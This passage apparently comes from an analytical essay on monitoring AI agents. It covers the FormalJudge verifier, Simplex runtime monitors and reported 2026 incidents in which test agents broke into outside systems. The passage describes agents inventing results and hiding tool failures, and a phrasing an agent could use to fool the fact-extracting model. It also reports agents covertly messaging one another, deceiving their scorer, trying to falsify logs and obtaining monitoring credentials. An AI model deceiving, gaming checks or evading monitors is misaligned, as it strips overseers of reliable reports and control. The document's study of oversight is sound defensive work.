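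The limit also applies only to the average. A policy that accepts 1 percent of wrong answers will accept 100 out of 10,000, and all 100 could be the most dangerous kind. The proof also assumes that the more resource-intensive check is always right. If that check is a learned auditor that the system can fool, the policy will use fewer resources but reproduce the auditor's mistakes.

### An auditor that supplies facts to a rule

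Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, a February preprint, reverse the order. A language model reads the record of what an AI agent did and extracts facts from it, and a fixed program reaches the verdict. Their system, FormalJudge, works in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the requirements into small factual questions, most of which have yes-or-no answers.
2. Ordinary code reads the facts that the record stores in a fixed format, such as prices and dates. The language model answers the remaining questions, and sees only the relevant part of the record for each.
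3. The model writes rules that combine the answers, in a formal language called Dafny.
4. Z3, a solver for logical formulas, works out whether the answers satisfy the rules.

For example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel from the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight for $450 and a hotel for $300. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the flight lands on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on 15 March. A judge model that reads the whole record may overlook the one-day difference, but a program that compares the two dates will catch it.

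The same method can detect some kinds of deception. One agent had to summarise a confidential briefing, but its file reader failed. The agent invented a detailed policy memo and didn't mention the failure. FormalJudge extracted three facts: a tool had failed, the agent had given a substantial answer, and it had disclosed no problem. One of FormalJudge's five deception rules classifies that combination as deceptive. A plain judge model rated the memo coherent and the agent honest.

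With Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model in every method, these were the ranges of accuracy across seven agents:

| Test | Plain judge model | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 53–72% | 59–72% | 72–84% |
| Breaches of users' requirements | 59–74% | 62–76% | 64–82% |
| Invented results | 61–71% | 70–80% | 90–97% |

The researchers also varied the capability gap between judge and agent on the test of invented results. Plain judge models were right 78 to 85 percent of the time about agents with 7 billion parameters, but only 62 to 71 percent about agents with 72 billion. FormalJudge's accuracy stayed above 90 percent, even when a 7-billion-parameter model extracted the facts about a 72-billion-parameter agent. All these agents are much weaker than current ones.

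The comparison on invented results probably makes FormalJudge look better than it is. To create deceptive cases, the researchers broke the agents' tools, and they counted an agent as deceptive if it then gave a substantial answer without admitting the failure. One of FormalJudge's rules tests for almost exactly that, while the plain judge had to decide what counted as deception. So the experiment shows that a small model can apply a definition of deception once people have turned it into simple questions, but not that it could find a kind of deception nobody had defined.

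In the other two tests, the verdicts treated as correct came largely from frontier models, so accuracy partly measures agreement with those models. In the test of users' requirements, a language model, not the solver, also combined the results into the final verdict.

A solver can't correct a wrong fact it is given. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes chose the wrong requirements or misread the record. If the model answers each question correctly 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three facts in the memo example right 94 percent of the time, but all 15 facts in the full test right only 74 percent of the time. Many of these errors won't change the verdict, but the solver can't identify the ones that do.

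An agent could also cause such errors on purpose. Suppose the invented memo ended with "some source material may not have displayed fully". If the language model counts this as disclosing a problem, the rule about hidden tool failures no longer applies, and the memo may pass. The preprint describes the method as immune to persuasion because the solver ignores explanations, but the model that supplies the facts still reads the agent's words. Facts that ordinary code takes from a log don't have this weakness, as long as the agent can't alter the log. A designer should take as many facts as possible from sensors and use the language model only for the rest.

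The researchers also showed agents the rules they had broken and let them try again. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7 to 99.8 percent in three rounds. Precise feedback is useful, but it also gives agents a chance to game the rules, as models sometimes do in training.

### Simplex and runtime monitors in aviation

Engineers have long used simple monitors to control software too complicated to verify. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover.

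Suppose the complex controller is driving a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. But the monitor checks only ten times a second, and the car may be accelerating by up to 3 metres per second every second. By the next check, the car could be about 2 metres closer to the wall and need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller now if the gap is below about 43.2 metres.

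The calculation would still hold if the complex controller were a neural network that nobody understands, or even one trained to hit the wall. The monitor needs only the speed, the distance and what the brakes can do, so it doesn't have to measure the quality of the driving.

Aircraft use the same idea. Sha cited the Boeing 777, which had an advanced flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's. The advanced controller had to stay within limits from which the simpler one could take over. On F-16 fighters, a system compares the plane's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls the plane up if the pilot doesn't react in time to avoid a crash. The US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

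Aviation also shows that a false alarm can cause harm when a rule triggers an action automatically. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty readings from that sensor contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Simplex needs a safe fallback, which many AI tasks lack. Refusing a payment usually does little harm, but stopping the hospital's plan at step 500 could leave half the wards on one network and half on another. A monitor would have to act while the old network could still take over.

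The precedent stops applying when the monitored system works against its monitor. The car's guarantee assumes that the complex controller can't alter the distance reading, the monitor's code or the brakes. Engineers can usually make this assumption in aviation because flight software doesn't look for ways to deceive its sensors, but AI agents sometimes do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that most of the agents' effort went into deceiving the program that scored them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This included a large project to falsify the records of their own actions.

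According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the observed tampering attempts changed the logs that the company's graders and monitors read. This is evidence that a log can remain reliable when agents try to alter it. But the agents came close to succeeding, since they also obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had entered other organisations' systems. We can work out from their accounts who or what first detected the intrusions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the early warnings at OpenAI, and Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates Anthropic's earliest incident to April.

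| What the models did | Who or what noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages on an internal server, 12 May | A team at OpenAI, in late May | About two weeks |
| They used the messages to move through the network | A monitoring tool, 27 June | Not stated |
| Their activity preceded a server failure, 4 July | Staff repairing the server, 5 July | Within a day of the failure |
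| They broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | At most five days |
| They entered more of OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | The monitoring tool | Same day |
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems, from April | A review of old transcripts, 23–24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |

OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face breach while investigating the 19 July alert, which concerned separate activity inside its own systems. Staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, nine days after the breach began and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI's account of its response doesn't say what had alerted Hugging Face.

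Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic says that it stopped all cyber evaluations on the first day of the review and identified all three incidents the next day. The evidence was already in the transcripts, but nobody had looked for it before the review.

The most instructive warning came on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. The tool raised an alarm and responders traced it to the agents' message board, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. Axios doesn't report their reasons. In the earlier arithmetic, this counts as a miss caused by the people who judged the alarm, since the sensor had caught the failure.

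These incidents don't settle whether fixed sensors or learned auditors are better at detecting such behaviour. OpenAI describes the 19 July alert as concerning unusual identity-related activity, so it could have come from either a written rule or a trained model. Learned auditors also had little chance to detect the behaviour, because Anthropic ran its tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring, and OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding, with less attention to research tests.

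OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer. But it's OpenAI's own claim about a case it had already studied, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate.

The company has since combined a learned auditor with a fixed rule. A model reads the agents' reasoning and actions, and staff receive its severe alerts at any hour. If they can't show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If an alarm like the one in June counted as severe, staff would have to show that it was false to keep the evaluation running. Whether staff follow the rule will depend partly on how often the model raises false alarms. Over 141,000 runs, one false alarm per 10,000 runs would mean about 14 needless investigations, and one per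 100 would mean 1,410. At the higher rate, staff would soon have a strong reason to dismiss alarms quickly.
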